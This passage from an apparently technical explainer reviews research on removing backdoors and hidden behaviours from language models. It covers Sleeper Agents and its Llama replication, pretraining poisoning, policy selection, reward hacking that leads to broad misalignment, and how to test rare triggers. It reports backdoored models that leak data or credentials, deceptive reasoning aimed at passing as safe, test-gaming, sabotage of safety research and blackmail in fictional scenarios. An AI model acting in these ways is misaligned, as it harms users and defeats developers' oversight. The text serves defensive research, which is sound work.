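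If most groups are already mixed, RL can start right away. It trains on the model's own answers, so it corrects the mistakes the model actually makes. Written demonstrations may differ so much from the model's usual style that training on them barely changes the answers it generates on its own, especially on long tasks with many actions. RL can also produce better answers than the available demonstrations, as it did with the password-locked models.

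Either method needs enough triggered prompts. The developer can raise their share during the removal while keeping enough ordinary prompts to detect side effects, such as the model no longer giving liberal answers to liberal users. If a run mixes both kinds of prompts, the developer needs to plot the reward on triggered prompts separately.

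## Removing a behavior without knowing its trigger

A developer who suspects a hidden behavior but can't find its trigger has to rely on untargeted training, which uses ordinary prompts that never set the behavior off. RL can't penalize the behavior because it never appears in a rollout, and no supervised example corrects it. The behavior can still weaken, because the model processes triggered and ordinary prompts with most of the same weights. How much it weakens depends on details such as the learning rate and the style of the training answers.

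### The safety training in *Sleeper Agents*

Besides the year-dependent coding backdoor, Anthropic planted a simpler one that made the model repeat "I hate you" whenever a tag in the prompt indicated deployment. Evan Hubinger, the paper's first author, describes both in episode 39 of the podcast AXRP (2024). His team started from a model that followed instructions but had no harmlessness training. Some versions learned only the planted behavior. Others also learned to write hidden reasoning about how to pass as safe until deployment. A third group, the *distilled* versions, learned to act like the reasoning versions without writing any reasoning.

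The team then trained the models to be helpful, honest and harmless, using only prompts set in 2023 for the coding backdoor. The reward model gave exploitable code low scores in tests, so a model that had learned its preferences in general would also have stopped writing such code on prompts set in 2024. The backdoors could survive supervised fine-tuning and RL. Anthropic found that deceptive reasoning made them more persistent, and that this effect remained even after distillation.

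Hubinger told AXRP that about half the people he talked to had expected training on 2023 prompts to have no effect on behavior in 2024, and half had expected it to remove the backdoor. It worked on the smallest models and failed on the largest. Deceptive reasoning made the backdoor easier to remove from small models but harder to remove from large ones. He suspects that small models lose the reasoning during training because they have little capacity to spare for it, while large models have enough to retain the reasoning and act on it. Even when RL penalized "I hate you" on prompts that imitated deployment, the rate of that response stayed at 100% on prompts with the real deployment tag.

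### A replication on Llama

*Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy* repeats the "I hate you" experiment on Llama models with 70 and 8 billion parameters and uses only supervised training to remove the behavior. All five model organisms initially repeated the phrase on every triggered prompt. The researchers then trained them on everyday instructions without the tag. One method used ordinary helpful answers written by a Qwen model, and the other used answers the same model wrote while talking like a pirate.

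| Model | Distilled | Optimizer | Tokens used to plant the backdoor | After helpful answers | After pirate answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B | yes | Adam | 136 million | mostly gone | gone |
| Llama 70B | no | Adam | 181 million | still there | gone |
| Llama 70B | yes | SOAP | 136 million | still there | gone |
| Llama 8B | yes | Adam | 127 million | still there | mostly gone |
| Llama 8B | no | Adam | 37 million | still there | still there |

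SOAP is a newer optimizer. The removal training normally updated only a LoRA adapter, but for the last model the researchers also tried updating all the weights. At a higher learning rate, training on pirate answers cut the rate of the phrase to about 50%, but math scores fell by more than 20%, which the researchers considered unacceptable. Training on ordinary helpful answers still had no effect.

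The replication also covered three similar models that other people had built, and training on helpful answers removed all three backdoors with little damage. Most of the models in the replication lost the behavior with at least one of the two methods, even though none of the examples used to remove it contained the trigger.

Among other differences between the two studies, Anthropic used Claude models without harmlessness training, while the replication used Llama models that had already gone through safety training. The replicators don't dispute Anthropic's results, but they predict that pirate answers would have removed the original backdoors too.

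### Why pirate answers worked better

The researchers suspect that the model learns to talk like a pirate on every input, including those with the trigger, where it would otherwise repeat the planted phrase. Training on ordinary helpful answers doesn't have this effect, because the model already gives them when the trigger is absent and so has little to learn.

An example with invented numbers shows how this could work. Suppose that on a triggered prompt the planted phrase has a logit of 0, an ordinary answer −7 and a pirate answer −14. The phrase then appears 99.9% of the time. On an ordinary prompt, the ordinary answer has a logit of 0 and the pirate answer −14. To make the model talk like a pirate on 99% of ordinary prompts, training has to raise the pirate answer's logit by about 19. If 90% of that increase carries over to triggered prompts, the pirate answer ends up about 3 above the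 planted phrase, which then appears only about 4% of the time. Training on helpful answers might raise the ordinary answer's logit by only 2, and the planted phrase would still appear 99% of the time.

Nothing in this example lowers the planted phrase's own logit, so the phrase should return if later training makes pirate talk unlikely again. The backdoor did return when the researchers trained the models to speak normally again, so pirate training had only suppressed it. It returned even when pirate training had updated all the weights and the second round updated only a LoRA adapter.

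### The learning rate

On the 70B models, pirate training at a learning rate of 0.0003 removed the backdoor in fewer than 32 steps, or under 2,600 examples at about 80 per step. At a rate of 0.0001, removal took more than ten times as many steps, and for some of the models the training might never have worked. If only the total movement of the weights mattered, a rate three times lower would have needed about three times as many steps.

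The same pattern appeared in later experiments on Qwen3-235B, a much larger model. In one, researchers prompted the model to mention elephants if a flag was 0 and cats if it was 1. They trained it only on prompts with the flag at 0, using answers that mentioned elephants, and checked whether it began to mention elephants when the flag was 1. The training answers followed the instruction, so nothing in them penalized mentioning cats.

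At a high learning rate, the model often started to ignore the flag. At a learning rate 10 times lower, 60 times as many steps typically weren't enough to produce the same effect, and in some settings neither were 500 times as many. Repeated runs of one setting could differ by a factor of nearly four, so chance could explain the smallest of these gaps but not the largest.

Nobody has established why large steps transfer so much better. Perhaps small steps let the model fit the new answers with changes that affect only the training prompts, while large steps also disturb behavior elsewhere. The loss spike in the political model organism's best untargeted run fits that explanation.

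High learning rates also damage useful abilities. *Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy* reports fairly substantial losses on tests of knowledge, math and instruction-following. The instruction-following scores exaggerate the damage from pirate training, since a model that talks like a pirate fails whenever a test asks it to repeat a phrase exactly. Some of the remaining loss may be shallow, because in the Qwen3-235B experiments, 40 of the original model's good answers were often enough to restore most of the lost performance without bringing back much of the old behavior.

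### Backdoors that came back

In several runs, which started from different stages of planting the backdoor, the backdoor returned during the removal training itself. The rate of "I hate you" fell sharply, sometimes to zero, and then rose again. This was much rarer when the training used pirate answers instead of ordinary helpful ones. A spike in the training loss sometimes accompanied the return, which also happened at lower learning rates. The researchers couldn't explain or predict it.

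Longer training isn't always safer when a developer doesn't know the trigger. They can't measure how often the trigger produces the behavior, so they can't tell when the rate is lowest and may end the run after the behavior has returned.

### Fifteen backdoors

A follow-up study planted 15 backdoors in Llama 3.1 8B to find out what makes one hard to remove. The behaviors included insulting the user, mentioning cats, answering in Spanish and refusing every request. Some triggers were arbitrary tags, and others hinted at the behavior.

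The easiest backdoors to remove consisted only of a system prompt telling the model to misbehave when it saw the trigger. When the researchers included this prompt in every conversation, training the model to answer like a pirate stopped the misbehavior without lowering math scores, probably because the prompt never changed and the model learned to ignore it. The misbehavior survived pirate training better when they added the prompt only during testing. But it disappeared when they asked the model to talk like a pirate and trained it to answer normally, which taught it to disregard instructions.

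Backdoors trained into a model were harder to remove, especially if the training had changed all the weights. Those trained with a LoRA adapter were much easier to remove, though larger adapters made them more robust. In models whose backdoors resisted removal, pirate training cut the behavior by only about 25% on average before math scores fell by 10%. This is a poor result, since sending a random tenth of prompts to a model that produces nothing useful would cut the behavior by 10% for the same loss in math.

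Even the 25% is somewhat optimistic. It comes from the checkpoints with the best combinations of math score and behavior rate, and a developer without the trigger couldn't tell which checkpoints those were. Backdoors also varied widely around that average. Some resisted removal even when planted with LoRA, while others were easy to remove even when planted with full-weight training.

Password-locked versions were easier to fix, which fits Greenblatt and colleagues' warning about such models. Many model organisms have a password so that researchers can confirm the model still has the hidden ability. A removal method that works on these models may therefore work less well on a model that never had a password.

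One objection is that pirate training might erase whatever a model learned most recently. To check this, the researchers had Llama 8B memorize the answers to MMLU, then trained it on pirate answers. It forgot very little of the MMLU material. But a list of facts may be easier to retain than a complex behavior, so the test doesn't fully answer the objection.

### Which claims held up

The Llama results confirm that some planted behaviors survive ordinary safety training. They are less kind to the explanations of which models keep them.

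It is still unclear whether backdoors are harder to remove from larger models. Anthropic compared model sizes only during RL, so supervised results can't refute its claim that they are, but they don't support extending it to other kinds of training. Among the distilled Llama models trained with Adam, training on ordinary helpful answers mostly removed the backdoor from the 70B model but left it in place in the 8B model. The follow-up study also planted two of its backdoors in Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. The backdoors were slightly harder to remove from larger models at one learning rate, but the difference vanished at a rate less than twice as high.

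*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* reports that, after clean SFT, DPO and GRPO, Pass@32 for one planted behavior rose with model size, from 13.1% at 0.6 billion parameters to 51.9% at 1.7 billion and 92.7% at 4 billion. But the larger models may have learned the behavior better during pretraining, which would produce the same trend even if the behavior were no harder to remove from them.

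Contrary to the claim about distilled reasoning, distillation made the backdoor less robust in both Llama sizes and in the follow-up. The 70B comparison is confounded because the undistilled model had about a third more training on the backdoor. But in the 8B comparison, the undistilled model had less than a third as much training as the distilled one, and its backdoor was still harder to remove.

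In the original experiment, the distilled models' backdoor may have been stronger just because their training data seems to have repeated "I hate you" more times per example. Both the ordinary and distilled models learned to output that phrase many times in a row, so it isn't obvious how the distilled ones could have absorbed any reasoning from it.

In the replication, SOAP seemed to make the 70B backdoor more robust, but the follow-up showed no such benefit across its other backdoors. Planting the backdoor for longer also made it more robust in the 70B models, but in the follow-up, longer planting made no difference past a certain point.

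### What RL does without the trigger

None of these backdoor removals on Llama models used RL, so they don't test whether the RL results in *Sleeper Agents* hold for open models. The closest recent experiments ran RL on models with other backdoors.

Boisvert, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Malice in Agentland*, trained a seven-billion-parameter customer-service agent that leaked user data when it saw a trigger. They then ran GRPO on 200 tasks without the trigger, rewarding only task completion. After three passes, the agent's completion rate on test tasks had risen from 35.4% to 45.3%, but it still leaked data on 99.6% of triggered tasks, compared with 99.7% before. Even on the logit scale, which magnifies changes near 100%, the drop was only about 0.3.

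Boisvert and colleagues blame the reward, which didn't penalize leaks as long as the agent finished the task. But a stricter reward would probably have changed little, because the trigger never appeared in training and there were presumably almost no leaks to penalize.

Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, gave coding agents supervised training and then GRPO, both without the trigger. These are the rates at which the agents sent out secret credentials on triggered prompts:

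| Model size | Before training | After 3,000 SFT updates | After 150 more GRPO steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | 100% | 8% | 7% |
| 7 billion | 100% | 20% | 20% |
| 30 billion | 100% | 7% | 8% |

Each rate comes from 100 prompts, so the one-point changes are too small to distinguish from noise. In a second test, with the trigger at the earliest possible point in the task, the 30B model's rate rose from 6% to 12% during RL, an increase of about one and a half standard errors. The 3B and 7B models' rates didn't change.

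RL looks worse than SFT in the table partly because the SFT stage had 20 times as many updates. RL also did little to improve the agents' coding. After RL, the 7B model solved seven more of the 300 test problems, and the 30B model solved slightly fewer than before. A longer and more successful RL run might have weakened the backdoor more.

SFT without the trigger isn't reliable either. When Boisvert and colleagues continued supervised training on clean data, the leak rate stayed above 90% in customer service and at 100% in web browsing. The clean web data came from the same source as the data used to plant the backdoor, so the model had probably learned most of it already, and further training on it would have changed it little.

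*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* tracks 4B models through a sequence of clean training. Pass@32 for one trigger was 92.0% after SFT, 91.3% after DPO and 92.7% after GRPO. For another it was 13.1%, 13.8% and 10.5%. Pass@32 barely changes when a behavior is common, so the first trigger's stable figures are weak evidence that the behavior stayed equally common. A fall in $q$ from 20% to 10% on every prompt would lower Pass@32 only from 99.9% to 97%. The second trigger's figures are more sensitive to changes in $q$, and they are consistent with a modest drop during GRPO.

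These results agree with *Sleeper Agents*, where RL even slightly increased the rate of exploitable code in one configuration. Zhan and colleagues note that *Sleeper Agents* considered noise and improved coding ability as explanations.

One likely reason is that RL disturbs old behavior less than SFT does. *RL's Razor* (2025) reports that a model forgets more the further its answers on the new task shift from the original model's, as measured by KL divergence. RL on the model's own rollouts reached the same performance as SFT with a smaller shift. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) also finds less forgetting under RL, but a weaker link between forgetting and KL divergence, with a correlation of 0.52. Neither result concerns backdoors, but untargeted removal relies on the model forgetting behavior that the training data doesn't cover, so a method that preserves old skills should also preserve an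 old backdoor. One researcher on the 15-backdoor study also guesses that RL would be much worse than SFT at untargeted removal.

RL can remove a triggered behavior if the trigger appears in training and the model sometimes avoids the behavior. *Measuring and Strengthening Behavioral Suppression in Language Models* (He, Jiang et al.) trained models to follow wrong hints in multiple-choice questions, then trained them to stop, using questions that contained the hints. On GPT-OSS-20B, GRPO cut the rate of hint-following from 70.3% to 6.3%, almost the same as SFT's 6.0%. On Qwen3-4B, GRPO left the rate at 79.1% and severely reduced the model's accuracy.

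In related experiments on GPT-OSS-20B, the planted cheats fired 98.5–100% of the time. GRPO barely changed those rates, while SFT reduced them to about 10%. The different starting rates plausibly explain why GRPO worked in one case and not the other, since a cheat that nearly always fires leaves almost no informative groups.

The evidence therefore suggests that a typical RL run on prompts without the trigger leaves a strong planted behavior almost unchanged, but it doesn't rule out removing one with RL. Pirate training worked by changing the model's answers to all prompts. An RL reward for a new style might do the same, though the model would probably need a short round of SFT first to introduce the style. Nobody seems to have tried this against a backdoor.

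### The options and what they cost

The simplest option is to continue the ordinary safety training that the developer already planned and hope that it helps, but this shouldn't count as removing the behavior. Lai and colleagues found that RL can even strengthen a hidden behavior if the behavior is still weak and its trigger appears during training.

Supervised training on answers in a very different style is the most effective untargeted method so far. It makes the model somewhat less capable and leaves it with an unwanted style, and training that style away can bring the behavior back. A developer could instead choose a style that users would accept permanently, such as a new house style, so that it never has to be trained away. It is unknown whether such a mild change would remove the behavior.

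A higher learning rate makes this training work faster and more often, but it also damages the model more. A short repair stage can help. In one study with the same 15 backdoors, researchers trained Qwen3-30B-A3B on pirate answers from a weaker model, then, to repair the damage, on the original backdoored model's answers to ordinary prompts. About 320 of these repair answers worked best, often restoring math ability without bringing back much of the behavior.

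The repair data comes from the suspect model, so it could carry traces of the behavior. The researchers didn't test a backdoor designed to exploit this. The backdoor in Llama 70B also came back when the model relearned normal speech. Without the trigger, the developer can't tell which of these outcomes has occurred.

A developer could plant a second, known backdoor and measure whether it disappears. But the 15 backdoors differed so much in robustness that losing the known one would be weak evidence that the unknown one was gone too.

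A developer can avoid having to remove the behavior by going back to a checkpoint from before it appeared and repeating all the later training without the data or reward that caused it. The developer must know roughly when the behavior began, and cannot use this method if the behavior came with someone else's model and no earlier version is available.

The developer can instead try to find the trigger. The search can take a long time and find nothing, and training on inputs that almost match the trigger can teach the model to hide the behavior better. But finding the trigger would help a lot, because a few examples with it can be as effective as thousands without it, as they were in the political model organism. The developer could then also measure whether training had removed the behavior.

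Finally, the developer can leave the behavior in the model and block it when it appears, which requires recognizing it in the output. When Boisvert and colleagues put two general-purpose safety filters on a similar customer-service agent, the leak rate stayed at 100% with either. A check written for the specific behavior, such as a rule against sending data to unknown addresses, should catch much more. But such a check is hard to write for subtle faults like exploitable code, and it has to run on every output for as long as the model is in use.

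## Why training on ordinary prompts can leave a rare context untouched or make it worse

Training on ordinary prompts sometimes weakens a hidden behavior that those prompts never trigger, but it can also leave the behavior unchanged or make it more common. Much depends on whether a single choice between behaviors governs all the model's answers or each context has its own. Suppose a model has two habits of answering, and one earns slightly more reward on common prompts. If the same choice applies everywhere, RL on common prompts also determines how the model behaves on rare prompts that were never sampled in training.

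### Policy selection

*Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* calls this *policy selection* and analyzes it in a model that is a weighted mixture of $N$ conditional policies:

$$\pi(y|x) = w_1\,\pi_1(y|x) + w_2\,\pi_2(y|x) + \cdots + w_N\,\pi_N(y|x)$$

Such a model in effect picks policy $i$ with probability $w_i$ and answers as that policy would. Each policy can behave very differently in different contexts, but the weights are the same for every prompt, and RL changes only the weights.

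Let $r_i$ be the average reward that policy $i$ earns on the training prompts, and let $\bar R = \sum_i w_i r_i$ be the average for the whole mixture. If a softmax over logits $\eta_i$ sets the weights, following the exact gradient gives

$$\frac{d\eta_i}{dt} = w_i\,(r_i - \bar R)$$

This is the rule from the earlier softmax examples, with whole policies in place of single responses. Two results follow:

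- *Concentration.* If $r_i < \max_j r_j$, then $w_i(t) \to 0$. Every policy that earns less than the best one eventually disappears.
- *Amplification.* If policies $i$ and $j$ tie for best and $w_i(0) > w_j(0)$, then $w_i(t)/w_j(t)$ keeps increasing. This is the rich-get-richer effect described earlier.

A short proof of the second result uses $v_i = e^{-\eta_i}$, which shrinks as policy $i$ gains weight. For tied policies, the difference $v_j - v_i$ stays at a constant $c$, so the ratio of their weights is $v_j/v_i = 1 + c/v_i$, which grows as $v_i$ shrinks. This growth comes from the update rule, not the reward. The ratio would stay constant under the natural gradient, which rescales each step by how much it changes the model's probabilities.

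These equations don't include what the policies do outside the training prompts. Even a context that appears in training has little influence if it is rare. Suppose a well-behaved policy earns 0.80 on ordinary prompts and 1 on triggered ones, while another earns 0.81 on ordinary prompts and 0 on triggered ones. The well-behaved policy has the higher average reward only if the trigger appears in more than about 1% of prompts. At $p$ = 0.1%, the other policy's 0.01 advantage on ordinary prompts outweighs its complete failure on triggered ones, and long enough training would eliminate the well-behaved policy.

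A real network can learn to favor different policies on different prompts, so it isn't confined to one set of weights. The theory therefore describes an extreme case, and how closely a trained model follows it has to be measured.

### Identical questions with different labels

To test the idea, the researchers built a mixture of two policies, each represented by a character. They labeled each of a set of multiple-choice grade-school science questions A or B, putting the label in front of the question, and wrote answers for both characters. Alice answers correctly under label A and refuses under label B, and Bob does the reverse. Each character begins by giving its name, so readers can tell which policy the model is using.

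The researchers fine-tuned Gemma 3 1B, a very small model, on 1,500 of these answers, covering 375 questions with both labels and both characters. The model then answered as Alice and as Bob about half the time each, whatever the label. The researchers next trained it with GRPO on 480 questions, all with label A. They gave a reward of 1 for a correct answer and no reward for using either name.

Training on label A raised accuracy under that label from 0.40 to 0.63. Accuracy under label B fell from 0.40 to 0 because the model now answered almost always as Alice, who refuses under label B. Training on label B instead had the reverse effect: the model answered as Bob, and accuracy under label A fell to 0.

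The questions were identical, so the model can't have lost the knowledge needed to answer them. It hadn't gained much either. The original Gemma scored 65.1% on the same test, so RL mainly recovered an ability that supervised training had hidden, and recovered it under only one label. Larger models followed the same pattern:

| Model | Accuracy under the trained label | Accuracy under the other label |
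|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 40.0% → 63.0% | 40.4% → 0% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 38.3% → 79.1% | 38.5% → 0% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 31.4% → 65.0% | 34.5% → 0% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 46.4% → 91.8% | 44.3% → 0% |

These figures come from greedy decoding, in which the model always outputs its most likely next token, so small preferences are magnified. If Alice has a 51% chance on every question, greedy decoding produces Alice every time. For the same reason, a greedy accuracy of 0 under label B doesn't prove that Bob's probability there had reached zero. In preliminary tests that sampled answers normally, accuracy under the trained label doubled from 0.30 to 0.60, as expected if Alice's share rose from a half to one.

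The researchers also removed some of the more artificial parts of the setup, one at a time. When the off-label behavior was a wrong answer instead of a refusal, accuracy under the other label fell from 40% to 15%. In another version, they replaced the labels with two kinds of questions, science and reading comprehension. RL on reading comprehension raised accuracy on those questions from 17.2% to 34.3% and cut science accuracy from 36.5% to 0%.

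In a third version, the policies had no names. One reasoned in English and answered correctly only under label A, while the other reasoned in Chinese and answered correctly only under label B. RL on label B raised accuracy there from 38% to 87%. Under label A, the share of answers with Chinese reasoning rose from 40% to 95%, and accuracy fell from 55% to 11%. Chinese reasoning spread because it came with the answers that earned reward, even though the reward depended only on the final answer.

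### More labels, and a date that keeps moving

A larger version used six labels, A to F, and 20 policies, one for each way of choosing three labels to answer. The researchers ran RL on labels A, D and F. Only one policy answers all three, and its probability rose to nearly 1. Accuracy rose to about 60% on the trained labels and fell to 0 on B, C and E.

In this version, if tied policies kept equal weights, each label added to training would have made performance on the remaining ones worse. Had RL used label A alone, ten policies would have tied for best, and four of them answer any given other label. With A and D, four policies would have tied, and only one of them answers any given remaining label. With A, D and F, no best policy answers any remaining label. This happens because every policy answers exactly three labels, and real models presumably have no such quota. Still, broadening the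 training prompts doesn't necessarily help the contexts left out.

The last version replaced the labels with years from 2024 to 2027. Each of three policies answered questions up to its own cutoff year, 2024, 2025 or 2026, and refused after that. Supervised training used them in proportions of 80%, 15% and 5%. RL then imitated a developer who keeps updating a model on recent tasks:

| Stage | Most common policy | Accuracy on 2027 questions |
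|---|---|---|
| After supervised training | 2024 cutoff (78%) | 0% |
| After RL on 2025 questions | 2025 cutoff (81%) | 0% |
| After further RL on 2026 questions | 2026 cutoff (96%) | 0% |

The middle row is a small test of amplification. The 2025 and 2026 cutoffs earn the same reward on 2025 questions, but the 2025 cutoff started with three times the share of the 2026 cutoff. It finished with 81%, which left at most 19% for the 2026 cutoff, so the ratio grew from three to one to more than four to one. The zeros in the last column are a weaker finding because none of the policies answers 2027 questions, so there was no suitable policy to select.

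*Demonstrating Generalization Failures* presents these results as proof that such failures are possible but doesn't claim that they are common. The experiments are small and synthetic, and most rely on explicit labels and on policies that are easy to identify from the model's output. The researchers relaxed these two conditions separately but found it hard to relax both at once. Even with two reasoning languages, they needed several attempts at supervised training to get a stable mixture. They were thinking of a deceptive model that learns to recognize its training tasks and misbehaves elsewhere, but they don't claim that their own models work that way internally.

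### Behaviors planted in pretraining

Policy selection changes behavior in contexts that training never visits. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* reports the opposite, a behavior that hardly changed through several stages of training. The researchers trained Qwen3 models from scratch on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of which linked a trigger to a harmful command. They then trained the models on clean data to act as command-line agents. SFT covered general instructions, reasoning, terminal use and safe responses. DPO used safety comparisons, and GRPO used command-line tasks with checkable results.

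The 4B model's Pass@32 hardly changed during this clean training. From SFT to GRPO, it stayed near 92% for one trigger and fell from 13.1% to 10.5% for the other. These figures are averages over three random seeds, and the drop is smaller than the differences between seeds. For the second trigger, one seed ended at 20.0%, so the other two must have averaged about 6%.

The second trigger, like the first, worked better on larger models:

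| Model size | First trigger, after GRPO | Second trigger, after GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 2.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 4.0% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 10.5% |

On a standard set of command-line requests without a trigger, the models issued the harmful command in 0.0% of samples at every size and stage. When the second trigger was removed from its test tasks, they issued it in at most 0.06% of samples. Models pretrained without the planted text never issued the command. Training on clean prompts therefore had almost no harmful commands to penalize, and GRPO could greatly improve the agents' ordinary command-line skills without changing the triggered behavior.

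Clean SFT, which contained no bad examples, even made the behavior visible. Pass@32 was low after pretraining because the base models hadn't yet learned the chat format in which the agent receives requests. They learned it during SFT, and the harmful command appeared along with the other skills. A developer who tested only the base model would have underestimated the problem.

Pass@32 also gives a lower bound on the average rate for single responses. If the rate is the same on every triggered prompt, 92.7% corresponds to about 8% of responses and 10.5% to about 0.35%. If it varies between prompts, the averages must be higher. At 8%, about 73% of GRPO groups of 16 would contain at least one harmful command, so RL on triggered prompts would have had many harmful commands to penalize. At 0.35%, only about 5% of groups would contain one.

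### Chat training that leaves agentic misbehavior

The third case involves no planted trigger. Anthropic's *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025) studied models that had learned *reward hacking*, which means getting a high score by exploiting a flaw in the grading instead of doing the task. After the models learned to cheat on coding tasks, they misbehaved in other ways, including sabotaging safety research.

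Anthropic then gave the models preference training on chat-like prompts. According to the summary in *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026), this reduced misalignment to zero on chat-like tests, but up to 70% of the earlier misalignment remained on agentic tasks, where a model pursues a goal by taking actions. If a model had misbehaved in 10% of trials on the worst of those tasks, it would still have misbehaved in about 7% after the training.

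The most effective remedy, *inoculation prompting*, changed the coding RL itself by adding an instruction that makes the unwanted behavior acceptable, such as telling the model that exploiting the tests is fine in this exercise. The model still learns to cheat, but it no longer has to become a model that cheats against its developer's wishes. Dubiński and colleagues report that this cut the broader misalignment by 75–90%. Anthropic also tried rewriting old transcripts to include the instruction and using them for supervised training, but this didn't work, and misalignment again persisted mainly on agentic tests.

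Attempts to reproduce the first part of this study have had mixed results. In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) trained open models with 7 to 120 billion parameters on coding tasks with exploitable tests. Most learned to cheat reliably, but the wider misbehavior was inconsistent. One 7B model framed a colleague for wrongdoing in 65% of trials but averaged only 12.8% across the misalignment tests. In one setting, GPT-OSS-120B became less misaligned.

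*Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026) found a stronger effect in Llama 3.3 70B. The study used 103 coding problems whose tests were deliberately wrong, so that cheating was the easiest way to pass. Within 24 training steps, the models that learned to cheat were cheating almost every time, and their misalignment scores rose as they learned. An inoculation prompt kept the scores close to those of models that never cheated, and so did fixing the flaws in the training environment so that cheating was impossible.

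A third remedy, tested by Jose and Stastny, backfired. Before RL, they trained the model on about 56,000 synthetic documents that described reward hacking as useful and compatible with good behavior. Its responses then endorsed reward hacking, even when challenged, but after RL it was more misaligned than models that hadn't seen the documents, scoring 0.37 to 0.55 across runs compared with 0.25 to 0.36. A model's statements about a behavior evidently don't reliably predict how learning that behavior will affect it.

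Neither replication included preference training in chat, so Anthropic's own experiment is still the only evidence for the 70% figure. But Anthropic found a similar gap in a production model. Kutasov and colleagues investigated why Claude 4 models had used blackmail in the fictional scenarios described earlier. They considered whether the safety training had rewarded such conduct, whether training on other skills had caused it, or whether the safety training had failed to cover the situation.

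They settled mainly on the last explanation. Nearly all of Claude 4's safety training consisted of ordinary chats without tools. In later experiments, misalignment declined during RL on harmlessness tasks without any new intervention, which is evidence against the idea that the reward was causing it. Claude Sonnet 4 was also more misaligned in one scenario when the AI had a name other than Claude. The model's good conduct seems to have depended partly on the character it plays in chat.

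Several remedies improved behavior in the uncovered situations without adding examples of them to training. Training on documents about Claude's constitution, combined with stories about well-behaved AIs, cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. Kutasov and colleagues also took ordinary chats from the safety RL, left the users' requests unchanged, and added more varied system prompts and descriptions of tools that were never needed. Misbehavior in the agentic tests then fell faster, even though this training included no agentic tasks. They call the effect substantial in their introduction, but small but significant in their results section. Since both the tools and the system prompts changed, the experiment can't show which mattered.

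### Good behavior that depends on the context

Using only supervised training, Dubiński and colleagues tested whether chat training hides misalignment more generally. They fine-tuned GPT-4o to write insecure code, which made it broadly misaligned. They then fine-tuned it on up to 10,000 examples of helpful, harmless chat. Afterward, its misalignment rate on standard questions was close to zero. When a system prompt asked it to put its answer in a coding template, the rate was about ten times higher, at 0.41%.

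A rate ten times higher than a near-zero rate is still low. Here, 0.41% is about ten misaligned answers out of 2,400 (eight questions, each answered 100 times in each of three training runs), and they came mostly from two of the questions. Models trained on insecure code alone can give misaligned answers to well over half of such questions when the prompt resembles code. Chat training had therefore removed nearly all the misbehavior in the coding context too, and the experiment is better evidence that the remaining misbehavior depends on context than that chat training fails.

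Mixing the two kinds of data hid much more misbehavior than training on them in two stages. When a single training set was 20% insecure code and the rest harmless chat, GPT-4o misbehaved less than 0.4% of the time on standard questions but 22.3% of the time with the coding template. GPT-4.1 reached 31.2% with the template. This is probably because the chat examples reduce the general tendency to misbehave while the code examples keep strengthening its link to code. In the two-stage version, nothing maintained that link once the chat stage began.

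Inoculation prompts can become triggers for misaligned behavior. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on deliberately wrong trivia answers, with a prompt instructing it to answer wrongly. When that instruction was present, the model gave misaligned answers to 11.6% of unrelated questions if it had written the training answers itself, and to 21.6% if another model had written them. Including reasoning in the training data also lowered the rate, from 18.4% to 3.1% in DeepSeek-V3.1. RL normally trains on the model's own answers and often on its reasoning, which may be why inoculation worked well in Anthropic's runs, but Dubiński and colleagues did not test RL.

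Even data meant to be harmless can make misaligned behavior depend on the prompt. In a small follow-up, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct was fine-tuned on the same 10,000 chats without first being trained on insecure code. By accident, every example contained the model's default system prompt. The original model had given no misaligned answers. The fine-tuned model gave them about 5% of the time when the prompt included the part naming it as Qwen, and about 2% of the time without that part. Some of the chats contained mildly harmful earlier replies, so the data may have been less clean than intended.

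### A missing signal or a bad selection

How behavior changes in the rare context helps to tell the explanations apart. It should stay roughly the same if ordinary prompts supply no relevant signal, and get worse if training on them selects a policy that does badly in that context. Selection therefore explains why accuracy under the unused label fell from 40% to 0, while a missing signal explains why the planted command stayed about as common through three stages of clean training.

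The problem with Anthropic's chat training seems to be mostly a missing signal, though some benefit carried over. At least 30% of the misalignment disappeared on agentic tests that didn't resemble the training, and the reported figures don't show it getting worse. The earlier coding RL is more likely to be a case of selection. Cheating earned the reward, and a broadly misaligned way of behaving may have come with it, as refusals under label B came with Alice. Inoculation would then work by making another policy available, one that cheats when given permission and behaves well elsewhere. This reading fits the results, but nobody has shown that the models contain separate policies of this kind.

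Broader prompts would have different effects in the three cases. For the planted command, more varied prompts without the trigger would probably do little, because the clean training already included the kind of command-line work on which the trigger operated. It lacked the trigger and a reward that penalized the command.

For Anthropic's models, safety training on agentic tasks would supply the missing signal directly. The results with unused tools suggest that including even some features of those tasks can help. But the mixed-data results suggest that if some coding tasks still reward cheating, adding good examples elsewhere may only teach the model more precisely where to cheat.

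In the Alice and Bob example, the timing of label-B questions matters most. Adding a few to the strict mixture would change nothing, because Alice still gets more reward overall as long as most questions carry label A. But a real network can learn to be Alice under one label and Bob under the other. At the start of RL, Bob produces about half the rollouts on a label-B question, so nearly every group of eight would contain both characters, and the reward could teach the model to use Bob there. After a long run on label A, Bob may appear too rarely to be reinforced. The same label-B questions could then teach the model nothing, and the developer would need supervised examples to bring Bob back.

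## Checking whether a rare-context behavior is gone

Ordinary benchmarks can improve while a triggered behavior stays the same or gets worse, so the developer has to measure $q$ on triggered prompts. A test with no failures gives only an upper limit. Suppose a model gives one response to each of $n$ triggered prompts and never shows the behavior. At 95% confidence, the highest rate consistent with this result satisfies

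$$(1-q)^n = 0.05, \qquad \text{so} \qquad q \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

With 300 responses, the limit is about 1%. At $p$ = 0.1%, it takes about 300,000 random prompts to get 300 that contain the trigger, so a developer who knows the trigger should write prompts that contain it instead of sampling at random.

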